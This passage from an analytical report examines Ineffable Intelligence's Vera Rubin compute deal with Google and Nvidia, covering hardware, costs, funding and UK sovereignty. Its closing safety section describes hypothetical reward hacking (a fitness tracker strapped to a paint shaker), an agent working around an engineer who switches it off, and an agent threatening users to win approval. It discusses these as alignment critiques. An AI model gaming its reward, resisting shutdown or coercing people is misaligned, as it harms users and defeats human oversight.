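Ineffable and Nvidia planned to begin their joint engineering on Grace Blackwell, which also comes in racks of 72 GPUs. The table compares the Blackwell figures from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* with Nvidia's current figures for Rubin.

| Per GPU | Blackwell B200 | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 192 GB | 288 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 times |
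| NVLink | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.7 times |
| 4-bit arithmetic, dense | 10 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 3.5 times |
| 8-bit arithmetic, dense | 5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 3.5 times |

The gain in arithmetic speed is much smaller at 16 bits. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), which compares the rack with a later version of Grace Blackwell, gives a range of 1.6 to 5 times, and the low end is consistent with 16-bit arithmetic. This could matter to Ineffable because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to rounding. Khatri and colleagues got a better model in one of their setups just by calculating the last layer more precisely. A lab that had to train at 16 bits would get less than half of the 3.5-fold improvement.

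In late October 2026, after Ineffable had signed, Nvidia lowered the published bandwidth figures for Rubin's memory and NVLink. Amir (2026) described the edit as quiet in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second per GPU and NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3. The arithmetic speeds and the rack's memory size stayed the same, and the bandwidth to other racks rose by an eighth.

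The cuts affected two of the pressure points Nvidia named in May, but they are not large. A single agent with a policy of 8 billion weights can take at most 500 actions a second on a Blackwell GPU. On Rubin, that limit would have been 1,375 under the old specification and is 1,200 under the new one.

### What Google adds to the rack

Google rents these racks as A5X on bare metal, which means the customer's programs run directly on the hardware. Most cloud customers instead get a virtual machine, where a layer of Google's software sits between their programs and the physical computer. Removing that layer eliminates a source of small, unpredictable delays and gives engineers like Espeholt finer control over the machine, but it also means more work for a small team.

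Google also supplies the network between racks. In April, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (*What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, 2026) announced that Virgo, Google's new network for AI chips, could connect up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site and 960,000 across several. The 80,000 GPUs would fill about 1,100 racks and draw about 200 megawatts at Nvidia's per-rack rate. These are limits of the network and don't show how many GPUs Ineffable has ordered.

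Distance also makes the larger number less useful. Light needs about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so a round trip between two sites that far apart takes at least 10. SEED RL makes a round trip at every step, so at that distance each environment could take at most 100 steps a second. The delay would hardly slow IMPALA's actors, which have their own copies of the policy. So Ineffable could spread its actors over several sites only if it kept a copy of the policy at each one.

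In the June release, Kurian credits Jupiter, Google's general data-centre network. Jupiter is still in service; *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* (Barrett and Bartoletti, 2026) lists it as part of a database product that Google launched in September. Most likely, Virgo carries the traffic between GPUs in different racks, while Jupiter connects the cluster to storage and ordinary servers. Kurian mentioned Jupiter together with storage, which is consistent with this arrangement, but Google has not said what each network does in Ineffable's cluster.

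### From the training loop to the parts

The speed of choosing actions depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and Rubin has 2.4 times as much as Blackwell. Its memory capacity also helps, since one GPU could hold 18 copies of the 8-billion-weight policy or 18 different policies of that size. A population of 30 agents, like the one DeepMind trained for capture the flag, would fit on two GPUs even if each agent had a network that large. If Ineffable uses learned worlds, the network that generates the world could run in the same rack as the agents trained in it.

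Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an October announcement, gives Silver's technical reason for his choice. He said that a superlearner needs both a lot of computing power and very fast communication between producing experience and training on it, and he singled out the bandwidth between the Vera CPUs and the Rubin GPUs. Since hand-written simulators run on CPUs, this suggests that Ineffable means to run at least some of its simulators on the CPUs inside the rack.

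The link between the CPU and its GPUs is far faster than simple simulators need. In the SEED RL team's example, 100,000 small images a second amounted to 2 gigabytes. A Vera CPU can send its two GPUs about 900 gigabytes a second, or 45 million such images, which is more than its 88 cores could ever simulate. The speed would be useful for detailed 3D observations, or for training on a large store of past experience sent to the GPUs from the CPUs' memory.

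A shortage of CPU cores is more likely. The rack has 44 for each GPU. SEED RL's largest run had 65 for each TPU core, and those chips were much slower, so it took less experience to keep them busy. Vera's cores are at least fast, which matters because the steps of a single episode must run in order and can't be divided among cores. According to Nvidia, DeepInfra, a cloud company with early access, measured Vera at up to 2.2 times the speed of other CPUs in coordinating AI agents. That is a different job from simulating physics, but it also involves many small steps in sequence.

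Ineffable could rent more CPUs from Google, which markets several kinds of CPU machine for calculating rewards and running agents. Those machines are outside the rack, so their data would reach the GPUs over the slower network. The fast link that Silver praised would then carry data from only part of the simulation.

Updating the policy depends on arithmetic, memory and NVLink. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself and the running averages used to update it. An 8-billion-weight policy takes 128 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU. A 100-billion-weight policy takes 1.6 terabytes, the memory of six GPUs, before counting intermediate results. Only a policy approaching a trillion weights would need more than one rack. For anything smaller, the GPUs that share an update can communicate over NVLink instead of the network between racks.

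After each update, the learner has to send the new weights to the actors. At full speed, one GPU could send the 16 gigabytes of the smaller policy to another GPU in the same rack in about 11 milliseconds, or to one in a different rack in about 71. Either delay is minor if the learner produces a new version every 2 seconds. So the companies' argument for very fast links is convincing only if Ineffable's networks are huge, rather than the size of those in Silver's game-playing systems.

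Any GPU in the rack can either act or learn, and Ineffable's engineers can change the split in software. With the 4-to-1 split that Khatri and colleagues used, about 58 of the 72 GPUs would act and 14 would learn. With AlphaZero's 78-to-1 split, 71 would act and one would learn.

Software can also recover some of the time GPUs spend waiting. Barrett and Bartoletti report that reinforcement-learning jobs on Google's cloud kept their chips busy only about 40% of the time, and that interleaving independent jobs on the same chips raised this to as much as 70%. That is up to 1.75 times as much work from the same hardware, slightly more than the improvement in NVLink from Blackwell to Rubin. The tool that does this, llm-d, is open-source, so it isn't much of a reason to choose Google, and it is made for LLMs, so Ineffable might have to adapt it.

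### How far the tenfold claims carry over

Nvidia and Google both advertise Vera Rubin as having a tenth of the cost per token and producing ten times as many tokens per megawatt. Nvidia's figures come from one LLM, Kimi K2 Thinking, reading 32,000 tokens and writing 8,000. Hsiao (2026) observed in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* that selling the rack this way treats electricity, rather than chips, as the scarce resource. CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud that worked with Nvidia on the rack, measured the same tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt over Grace Blackwell when it ran another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, on a real machine.

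No single part of Rubin is ten times as good as Blackwell's. One likely contributor is the deadline that comes with serving people. Suppose that users expect a new token every 5 milliseconds. An old machine takes 4 milliseconds to read the model's weights and another 0.05 for each user it serves at the same time, so it can serve

(5 − 4) ÷ 0.05 = 20 users.

A new machine that is twice as fast at everything can serve

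(5 − 2) ÷ 0.025 = 120 users.

Doubling the speed multiplies the output by six because the old machine spent most of its time on the weights. Without a deadline, both machines could serve very large groups, and the gain would shrink towards a factor of two. Nvidia makes its cost claim for "highly interactive" use, where the deadline is tight.

Ineffable has no users waiting for an answer, so its agents can act in large batches. This brings its gain from Vera Rubin down towards the hardware's own improvements of 2.4 and 3.5 times. Quick actions are still somewhat useful, because slow ones lengthen each episode and leave the experience more out of date when it is used for training.

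Nvidia projects that training on a Vera Rubin cluster will need a quarter as many GPUs as on a Grace Blackwell one. Its example is pre-training an LLM with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month, but Ineffable leaves out pre-training. The LLM is also a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token to a few of its specialised parts. Those parts are on different GPUs, so this design benefits more than most from faster NVLink.

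The whole loop speeds up less than its fastest-improving part. A hypothetical lab might spend 100 hours on Grace Blackwell, with 60 spent choosing actions, 20 simulating and 20 updating, one after another. If Vera Rubin made these steps 10, 2 and 4 times as fast, they would take 6, 10 and 5 hours. The loop would then take 21 hours, making it 4.8 times as fast, and simulation would be the slowest part. With speedups closer to those of the raw hardware, 2.4, 2 and 3.5 times, the loop would take about 41 hours, making it 2.5 times as fast. The second estimate is safer for Ineffable until someone publishes a test of reinforcement learning from scratch on these racks.

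### When the machines arrived

In April Google promised A5X for later in 2026. At a conference in Taipei, Nvidia said that production shipments of Vera Rubin would begin in the autumn. Some racks came sooner, and *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported deliveries to cloud companies on 17 June, the day after the Ineffable deal.

On 21 July Nvidia announced that Google's first A5X instance was running for Ineffable. Espeholt thanked both companies for early access and said his team was "already testing infra for our superlearners". An instance is the unit a cloud customer rents, and it may be one rack or part of one. The announcement therefore shows that Ineffable could start adapting its software, but not how much of the large cluster existed.

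In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that volume shipments were beginning. Google and Nvidia announced in October that any customer would be able to rent A5X from November. Компьютерное Обозрение reports that availability in Europe would follow the November launch, while ServerNews reports that the November launch itself would be in Europe. There is still no public confirmation that the launch happened on time.

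By then other clouds had the same racks. Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that CoreWeave was offering them on 1 October. Amazon made them generally available on 1 December, as Buck (2026) announced in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*. Ineffable's early access put it two or three months ahead of CoreWeave's ordinary customers and more than four months ahead of Amazon's.

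### Blackwell now or Rubin later

Ineffable could have built its main cluster from Blackwell GPUs, which Google already rented out by the rack. Nvidia said in April that OpenAI was using those racks to run ChatGPT and that Thinking Machines Lab was using them for Tinker, a training service that other companies use for reinforcement learning on LLMs. Engineers had also had time to find Blackwell's faults, and a new generation of hardware brings new ones.

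Waiting for Vera Rubin saves time only if the job is long. Suppose a training run would take 12 months on Blackwell and Vera Rubin is 2.5 times as fast. A lab that waits five months for Vera Rubin, from June to November, and then trains for 4.8 months finishes after 9.8 months. If the run would take only three months on Blackwell, waiting makes no sense, because the lab would finish before the new machines arrived. Blackwell therefore suits a young lab's early experiments, and Vera Rubin suits its long runs. Ineffable's plan to start on Blackwell and move to Vera Rubin was sensible, and its early access in July shortened the wait.

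### Specialist GPU clouds

CoreWeave says it was the first AI cloud to get a Vera Rubin rack working, and it published a measurement from one. Nebius received its first rack in Finland in July, and Lambda promised racks for the second half of the year. These companies mainly rent out GPUs, and they might give a customer of Ineffable's size more attention than Google would.

The rack is the same Nvidia design whoever owns it, so Google's advantage has to come from what surrounds it. Google has a very large network, many kinds of CPU machine for simulators, and storage that can deliver 10 terabytes a second. A lab with very few staff may also prefer to have someone else run all this. These advantages grow with the number of racks that have to work together. If most of Ineffable's experiments fit inside one rack, a specialist cloud provider could serve the lab about as well, and the choice would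 depend on price and delivery.

### Google's own TPUs

Google makes a chip for reinforcement learning, but Ineffable did not announce any plan to use it. In April, Vahdat and Lohmeyer introduced two TPUs alongside A5X, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for "inference and reinforcement learning". TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of main memory, the same as a Rubin GPU, and a large amount of faster memory on the chip. Its links run at 19.2 terabits (2.4 terabytes) a second, a little slower than NVLink. Google advertises 80% better performance per dollar in inference than the previous TPU, but gives no comparison with Rubin.

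TPUs also connect in much larger groups. Google links 9,600 TPU 8t chips directly, while Nvidia's rack links 72 GPUs. The TPU group's total speed is 121 exaflops, equal to about 48 Vera Rubin racks if Google is counting 4-bit training arithmetic. A single very large policy would be easier to train on such a group because fewer of the connections between chips would have to cross a slower network.

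Silver and Espeholt know TPUs well from AlphaZero and SEED RL, so unfamiliarity does not explain the choice of Vera Rubin. Availability does not explain it either, since on its *AI Hypercomputer* page Google Cloud promised both A5X and TPU 8i for later in 2026.

A lab might still have good reasons to prefer GPUs. It can move software written for Nvidia's chips to Amazon, CoreWeave or any of a dozen other clouds, which gives it more bargaining power when it renews a contract. TPUs will not reach Oracle's cloud until 2027, and Barrett and Bartoletti say Oracle will be the first big cloud company besides Google to rent them out. Many simulators, including Nvidia's own Isaac Sim for training robots, also run on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia also gave Ineffable money, engineers and early access to its chips.

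Any of these could have decided the matter, but Ineffable has not explained why it chose GPUs over TPUs. Silver's remark about the link between Vera and Rubin gives a reason to like Vera Rubin, but he did not compare the system with any other. The choice need not be permanent. Mirendil, another young AI lab on Google's cloud, trains its models on both kinds of chip.

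## Estimating the size and cost, and who is paying

Ineffable has no revenue, so the number of racks it can rent depends on money from its investors. The companies have not disclosed the size or price of the order, but the lab's only announced funding round and the market price of GPUs allow a rough estimate.

### The seed round

Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, puts the post-money valuation (which includes the new cash) at $5.1 billion. Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed and their co-investors therefore valued Ineffable at $4 billion before the investment, about five months after Rose had set it up, and received roughly 22% of the company (1.1 ÷ 5.1). A seed round is a start-up's first substantial funding, and this was Europe's largest up to that point.

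The British Business Bank, the UK government's development bank, invested $20 million through a commercial subsidiary. It lists Google, Nvidia, Index, EQT, DST Global and several others as fellow investors. The government's Sovereign AI Fund invested separately. The fund usually invests £1 million to £10 million in a company and does not comment on individual stakes, according to the government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. Quartz cites a report that Nvidia's venture arm contributed at least $250 million. Google's share is not public.

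The table is based on the assumptions that everyone bought shares on the same terms, that the Sovereign AI Fund paid its usual maximum, and that a pound is worth $1.35.

| Investor | Amount | Share of the round | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (reported minimum) | $250 million | 23% | 4.9% |
| British Business Bank | $20 million | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Sovereign AI Fund (assumed) | $13.5 million | 1.2% | 0.3% |
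| Everyone else, including Google | about $816 million | 74% | 16% |

### What the money can rent

As an illustration, suppose that Ineffable spends half of the round on GPUs over two years and pays $8 per GPU-hour. Two years are 17,520 hours, so each GPU costs

17,520 × $8 = $140,160

and $550 million pays for about 3,900 GPUs, enough to fill 54 racks.

The price is the least certain part. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calculated a floor and a ceiling for the price of Vera Rubin. Their floor is $4.92. At that price, a specialist GPU cloud earns 15.6% a year on a five-year contract with 15% paid in advance, the same return as on a typical Blackwell project. They argue that the cloud company would not build for a lower price.

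Their ceiling is the price at which a customer might as well stay with Blackwell. On a five-year contract, the latest Blackwell GPUs cost about $0.70 an hour for each petaflop of 8-bit arithmetic. A Rubin GPU does 17.5 petaflops, so the ceiling is 0.70 × 17.5, or $12.25 an hour.

That is too high for Ineffable, because it assumes the customer benefits from all of Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in arithmetic. A Blackwell GPU does about 5 petaflops at this precision and so costs about $3.50 an hour. If Rubin runs a reinforcement-learning loop only 2.5 times as fast, the safer estimate, it is worth 2.5 × $3.50, or $8.75 an hour, on a contract of the same length.

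Prices vary widely with the length of the contract. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, gives August medians of $6.22 an hour for a B200 and $7.98 for a B300, both Blackwell models, rented on demand. Customers also tend to pay less than the advertised price. In October they were paying $2.74 an hour for the much older H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). So $8 an hour is a plausible price for a two-year Vera Rubin contract, though a large customer willing to sign for five years could probably pay less.

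| Price per GPU-hour | Where it comes from | GPUs | Full racks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.92 | SemiAnalysis's floor | 6,380 | 88 | 16–20 MW |
| $8.00 | The illustration | 3,920 | 54 | 10–12 MW |
| $9.63 | $0.55 per petaflop, a more cautious ceiling | 3,260 | 45 | 8–10 MW |
| $12.25 | SemiAnalysis's ceiling | 2,560 | 35 | 6–8 MW |

The lower power figures use Nvidia's optimistic 180 kilowatts per rack, and the higher ones scale up from Blackwell. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* lists up to 140 kilowatts for a rack of the latest Blackwell GPUs, and Nishball and colleagues put the power of each chip at 1,400 watts for that generation and 2,300 for Rubin. If the rest of the rack grows in proportion, a Vera Rubin rack needs

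140 × 2,300 ÷ 1,400 = 230 kilowatts

before cooling.

Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports prices of up to $8.8 million a rack, which provides a check on the floor price of $4.92 per GPU-hour. Two years' rent for a rack comes to $6.2 million at that price and $10.1 million at $8. At the floor price, a two-year tenant could leave before the rent had paid for the rack, let alone the building and electricity. Nishball and colleagues found that very large cloud companies pay much less for networking, which makes a whole cluster about 10% cheaper, so Google can accept somewhat lower rent than a specialist cloud. Even so, a price near $5 almost certainly requires a long contract.

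A long contract would also let Ineffable start with more machines than it can afford to keep. Five years at $4.92 an hour would cost about $215,500 per GPU. If the lab pays 15% at the start and the rest in equal instalments, it will have paid 49% after two years. Half of the seed round would then cover the first two years of a 72-rack cluster, and Ineffable would still owe about $570 million for the remaining three. Such contracts are common among AI labs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes even smaller labs signing for more than four years and paying over 20% upfront.

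Ineffable may also spend more than half of the round on computing. With at most 50 employees, it could pay each of them $1 million a year and spend only $100 million on staff in two years. If it spent all the rest on GPUs at $8 an hour, it could rent 99 racks for those two years, but it would have no money left for storage or for the extra CPU machines its simulators may need. At the floor price, the entire seed round would rent about 12,800 GPUs for two years, which is the most this money could plausibly rent for that long.

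### How large "one of the largest" is

All of these clusters are small by the standards of the leading AI companies. The 54-rack version has about 5% of the 80,000 GPUs that Google says A5X can connect at one site. Renting all 80,000 for two years at $8 per GPU-hour would cost $11.2 billion, ten times the seed round. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment, 75 to 100 times the power of 54 racks. According to SemiAnalysis, the big AI labs' long contracts start at around 50 megawatts, or 24,000 of the latest Blackwell GPUs.

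Google's phrase "one of the largest clusters of A5X" most plausibly describes a cluster of 50 to 100 racks. An order that size could well have been among Google's biggest for A5X in 2026, when Vera Rubin racks were only just reaching cloud companies, though it would not rank that high for long if the larger labs ordered A5X too. A much bigger cluster is possible, but 20,000 GPUs would cost $1.7 billion for two years even at the floor price. Ineffable could commit to that many only if it had unannounced funding, deferred most of the payments, or planned to use the full cluster for a short time.

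For research, though, even the small version is a lot of computing. At $8 per GPU-hour, $550 million buys 69 million GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues' study of how reinforcement learning improves with more computing used a little over 400,000, on older chips. AlphaZero's self-play in chess took 5,000 TPUs nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours. 3,900 GPUs would finish that in less than 12 hours even if they were no faster than Google's first TPUs. Ineffable should therefore be able to repeat Silver's earlier kind of experiment hundreds of times with different worlds and algorithms. Nobody knows how much experience a superlearner would need, so it is impossible to say whether Ineffable can afford one.

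### Investors who are also suppliers

Google and Nvidia each own part of Ineffable and also earn money from its training. Ineffable pays Google to rent the racks, and Google pays Nvidia earlier, when it buys them. Some of the money the two companies invested in April will therefore come back to them as revenue.

A simplified example shows why this bothers people who read company accounts. A chip maker invests $100 million in a start-up, which spends all of it on the maker's chips. Nishball and colleagues put Nvidia's target gross margin at about 75%, so the chips cost about $25 million to make. The chip maker reports sales of $100 million and a gross profit of $75 million. It also owns shares that cost it $100 million, although its cash has fallen by only $25 million. If the start-up fails, the shares become worthless and the chip maker records a loss of $100 million, perhaps years after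 it reported the sales.

Critics call this circular financing, and object that the sales look like demand from an independent customer when the seller supplied the money. Other investors may then pay too much for the seller's shares, and other companies may build too many data centres. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent customers the money to buy their products, and lost heavily when many of those customers went bankrupt. Selling shares is safer for the customer than borrowing, because a start-up never has to pay back its shareholders. But if Ineffable ran out of money, Google would lose both a customer and the value of its stake.

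Ineffable's deal is only partly circular. Nvidia's reported $250 million is less than a quarter of the round, and Sequoia and Lightspeed, which led it, don't sell chips. The deal is also small for Nvidia, since 54 racks at $8.8 million each come to $475 million, about 2% of the $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems that Nvidia expected to sell in a single quarter. The concern is more serious across all such deals. Nvidia has backed 48 new AI labs, according to *Sierra Hits a $30B Valuation, Nvidia Backs 48 AI Neolabs* (Dominguez, 2026). If most of them spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips, part of the demand for those chips depends on Nvidia continuing to invest.

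This matters less if somebody else would have bought the same chips, and in the first half of 2026 somebody almost certainly would have. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by nearly 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, although the chip was old. SemiAnalysis found that half the cloud companies it asked did not have even 64 H100s or newer H200s to rent, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In that market, Nvidia's investment in Ineffable mostly affected which customer got the racks. If demand weakens, Nvidia's investments will start to create sales it would not otherwise have made, and the critics' objection will be much stronger.

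The shortage is also the best argument for these deals from the lab's point of view. Cloud companies could choose their customers and insist on long contracts with large advance payments. A start-up without revenue was badly placed to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic for the newest machines, and having a shareholder that makes the chips must have helped. Ineffable's early access in July is consistent with this. Nvidia's engineers also have more reason to solve a customer's problems when Nvidia will profit from the customer's success.

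Nishball and colleagues call Nvidia the "central bank of AI", supporting other companies so that the whole market grows. They think it could have charged about 40% more for its Vera Rubin systems without losing customers, but held back partly to avoid trouble with competition regulators and partly to keep buyers from turning to rival chips. In their view, new labs get cheaper computing, and Nvidia gets customers who keep designing their software for its GPUs.

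That is useful to Ineffable, but it also makes it harder to infer from the purchase whether GPUs or TPUs are technically better. Google's interests are less clear. It earns rent on either chip, but it would not have to pay Nvidia for racks if Ineffable used Google's own TPUs.

### What other new labs have arranged

Kahn groups Ineffable with the "neolabs", AI companies founded in the past two years, often by people from DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. These companies can obtain computing power in different ways, as two other neolabs show.

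Thinking Machines Lab, cofounded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its seed round in 2025. In March 2026 the lab and Nvidia announced a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems over several years, and Nvidia also invested in the lab. By Nvidia's figures, a gigawatt is enough for 400,000 Rubin GPUs, about 100 times as many as in the illustration for Ineffable. Renting them at $4.92 an hour each would cost about $17 billion a year. The seed round would cover about six weeks of that, so the gigawatt is best understood as an ambition that depends on future revenue and much more investment. Ineffable has not announced a comparable figure, so its plans are harder to assess.

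Like Ineffable, Safe Superintelligence, cofounded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, set out to build superintelligence without selling products first. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that it would supply the lab with TPUs, and Reuters reported that month that both Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in it. So a lab can take money from Nvidia and still train on Google's chips. Ineffable probably had more freedom to choose TPUs than its list of shareholders suggests, though Safe Superintelligence, unlike Ineffable, had no announced joint engineering project with Nvidia.

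### The next round of funding

On the assumptions used here, Ineffable will have spent half of its seed money on computing by the second half of 2028. If it wants a larger cluster, it will need more money well before then, and because it has no product to sell, it will have to raise that money from investors.

Raising money looked easy in the spring. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) noted that AMI Labs, AI pioneer Yann LeCun's company, had raised $1.03 billion two months before. Dina's *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (2026) reported that in September two of Ineffable's backers, Index and Lightspeed, were in talks to lead a round of up to $700 million for Emulate, a start-up founded by former members of DeepMind's Genie team. The talks were a good sign for unproven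 labs, but Emulate may compete with Ineffable for the same investors' money.

Then shares in AI companies fell. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. After an especially bad day in November, Reuters described investors' worries about how companies were financing AI and what it would earn them (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Private valuations usually follow the stock market after a delay. Hornstein's *VC Firms Tap LP Pools, Warehouse Loans for Speedy AI Cash* reported in October that some venture firms had also been borrowing to join AI rounds quickly, and borrowed money tends to disappear first in a downturn.

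A lower valuation would leave Silver and the early investors with a smaller share of the company after the next round. If investors still valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion before putting in another $1 billion, they would get 1 ÷ 6.1, or 16%, of the company for that money. At half that valuation, they would get 1 ÷ 3.55, or 28%.

A downturn could also make GPUs cheaper, which would help a lab that rents them month by month but not one that had fixed its price for years. If Ineffable signed a long contract in June, near the height of the shortage, it could end up paying 2026 prices while newer labs rent the same machines for less. But prices could also rise. Akash Network cites reports that Nvidia's systems will cost 15% to 17% more in early 2027, in which case a fixed price would save Ineffable money.

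### The British claim to sovereignty

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in April that backing Ineffable would help ensure that Britain "isn't just an AI taker but an AI maker". The same government announcement describes home-grown AI as essential to national security. The investment does much more to make Britain an AI maker than to strengthen its national security.

Britain can fairly claim the company and its people. If Ineffable succeeds, Britain will get skilled jobs, tax revenue and engineers who may later start other companies. Sovereign AI also offers visa help to the start-ups it backs, which may be worth more than a small investment to a lab that recruits worldwide.

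The state has little influence as an owner. If the Sovereign AI Fund invested its usual maximum, the government holds about 0.7% of Ineffable. The British Business Bank's $20 million would rent slightly less than two racks for two years at $8 per GPU-hour. Even the whole Sovereign AI Fund, worth £500 million according to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*, would rent only 66 racks on the same terms. American firms led the round, and one could later buy Ineffable, as Google bought Silver's former employer DeepMind, also a London start-up, in 2014. Britain has since passed the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block a takeover on security grounds even if the state owns no shares, and this protects British control of Ineffable far better than a stake of less than 1%.

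Neither the shares nor the Act gives Britain control over the hardware, which The Next Web in June called "American-supplied" computing power. If Google puts the cluster in Europe, British or European courts would have some authority over the building. But an American company would still run the machines, and the US government controls the export of advanced AI chips. If Google or the US government cut off the service, Ineffable could keep copies of its networks and code but would have nowhere comparable to run them.

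Sovereign AI offers Ineffable access to the government's supercomputers, but they are not a real fallback. The most powerful, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips from two generations before Rubin, and Ineffable would have to share it with other researchers. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* announces a stake in OLIX, a British company that designs AI chips. The investment is a more direct attempt to reduce the dependence, but it can't help a lab that needs tens of racks now. OLIX would probably also need a foreign factory to make its chips, since Nishball and colleagues report that all the major AI chip designers are competing for the same advanced production lines at TSMC in Taiwan.

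Ineffable could have reduced its dependence slightly by renting from Nebius, a Dutch company with Vera Rubin hardware in Finland, but the chips would still have been Nvidia's. No British or European company sells a comparable machine, so Ineffable could not have become fully independent in 2026. Ministers can reasonably call Ineffable a British AI maker, provided they don't suggest that Britain could keep it running alone.

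## Keeping a self-taught system safe

Without human data, a superlearner starts with no human example of how to treat people. In its June report on the Google deal, Computer Weekly expected safety and ethical guardrails to be "a big hurdle" for Ineffable. The underlying problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended.

### What Silver and Mhatre have said

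When WIRED raised the problem in April, Silver said that simulation would help because researchers could watch how an agent behaves towards others, including less intelligent ones. Ravi Mhatre, a cofounder of Lightspeed, which co-led the seed round, told the magazine that he had pressed Silver on safety. Mhatre thinks the approach may be a better way to build aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour, though his firm's investment gives him an interest in thinking so. Neither man cited an experiment to support his view.

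Silver also promised to give everything he earns from his shares to charities that save lives. That removes personal profit as a reason for him to hurry, though his investors still have that reason.

Ineffable does not appear to have published a safety policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. A year-old lab has less to test, but Silver predicts superintelligence within three years, so the company ought to say in advance what result would make it stop.

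### Rewards that adapt to people

Silver and Sutton accepted in their 2025 essay that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent pursues its own goals for months, and that a system that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also described three features of learning from experience that could make it safer.

The most important safeguard is a reward that changes with the user's wishes. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a single reward for the agent. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that its rewards lead to more satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because the agent maximises the measured signals while the system around it maximises the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human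 feedback could then steer a large amount of learning.

Silver and Sutton apply the idea of an adaptive reward to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole Earth. With an adaptive reward, signs of human concern would change the AI's goal before it did so. They compare this to people revising each other's targets after seeing somebody game them, and admit that an adaptive reward does not guarantee perfect alignment.

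The proposal fits awkwardly with Ineffable's plan because it depends on people's reactions, while Huang and Lin promise "no human data to shortcut the system". Silver could reconcile the two by using people's reactions only to set goals, and the 2025 essay counts such reactions as part of an agent's experience. But Ineffable has not said whether people will influence its agents' rewards, and agents in a simulated world have no users to satisfy.

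The second feature is adaptability. An agent that keeps learning could work around broken hardware, and could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. These two skills can conflict, because an engineer who switches the agent off keeps it from getting reward, as a hardware fault can. The essay does not explain why an agent that has learned to work around faults would not also work around the engineer.

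Lastly, Silver and Sutton suggest that the physical world may limit how fast an AI can improve itself. A new drug, for example, still needs long trials, however clever its designer. Ineffable's plan greatly weakens this limit because simulators run far faster than laboratories. The limit would apply only once agents left the simulation, and it would hardly affect work on software or mathematics.

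### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the research institute Astera, replied to the essay that April in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning and not from LLMs, but he doesn't think they have even the outline of a way to make it safe. By the "technical alignment problem" he means the problem of what code to write if you want an AI to care about a particular thing.

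His argument starts from the fact that a reward function is a piece of code, and the agent maximises whatever the code measures. If it counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent can do well by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose that the reward is

reward = a × (thousands of steps) + (hours of sleep)

and that a starts at 1. A user who walks 10,000 steps and sleeps for 8 hours earns the agent 18 points. The shaker records 100,000 steps, and the same night's sleep brings the total to 108. The user complains, so the adaptive system cuts a to 0.1. Honest coaching now earns 9 points and the shaker 18. The shaker wins by 90a points whatever the value of a, until a reaches zero and the agent has no reason to encourage exercise at all.

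The designers could subtract points whenever the user is unhappy. That fixes the paint shaker problem if the user notices it, but the user's feedback then becomes another signal for the agent to maximise, and an agent with enough power could do that by threatening the user. Byrnes objects that the bi-level scheme's clever way of choosing among rewards doesn't help if every available reward leads to dangerous behaviour.

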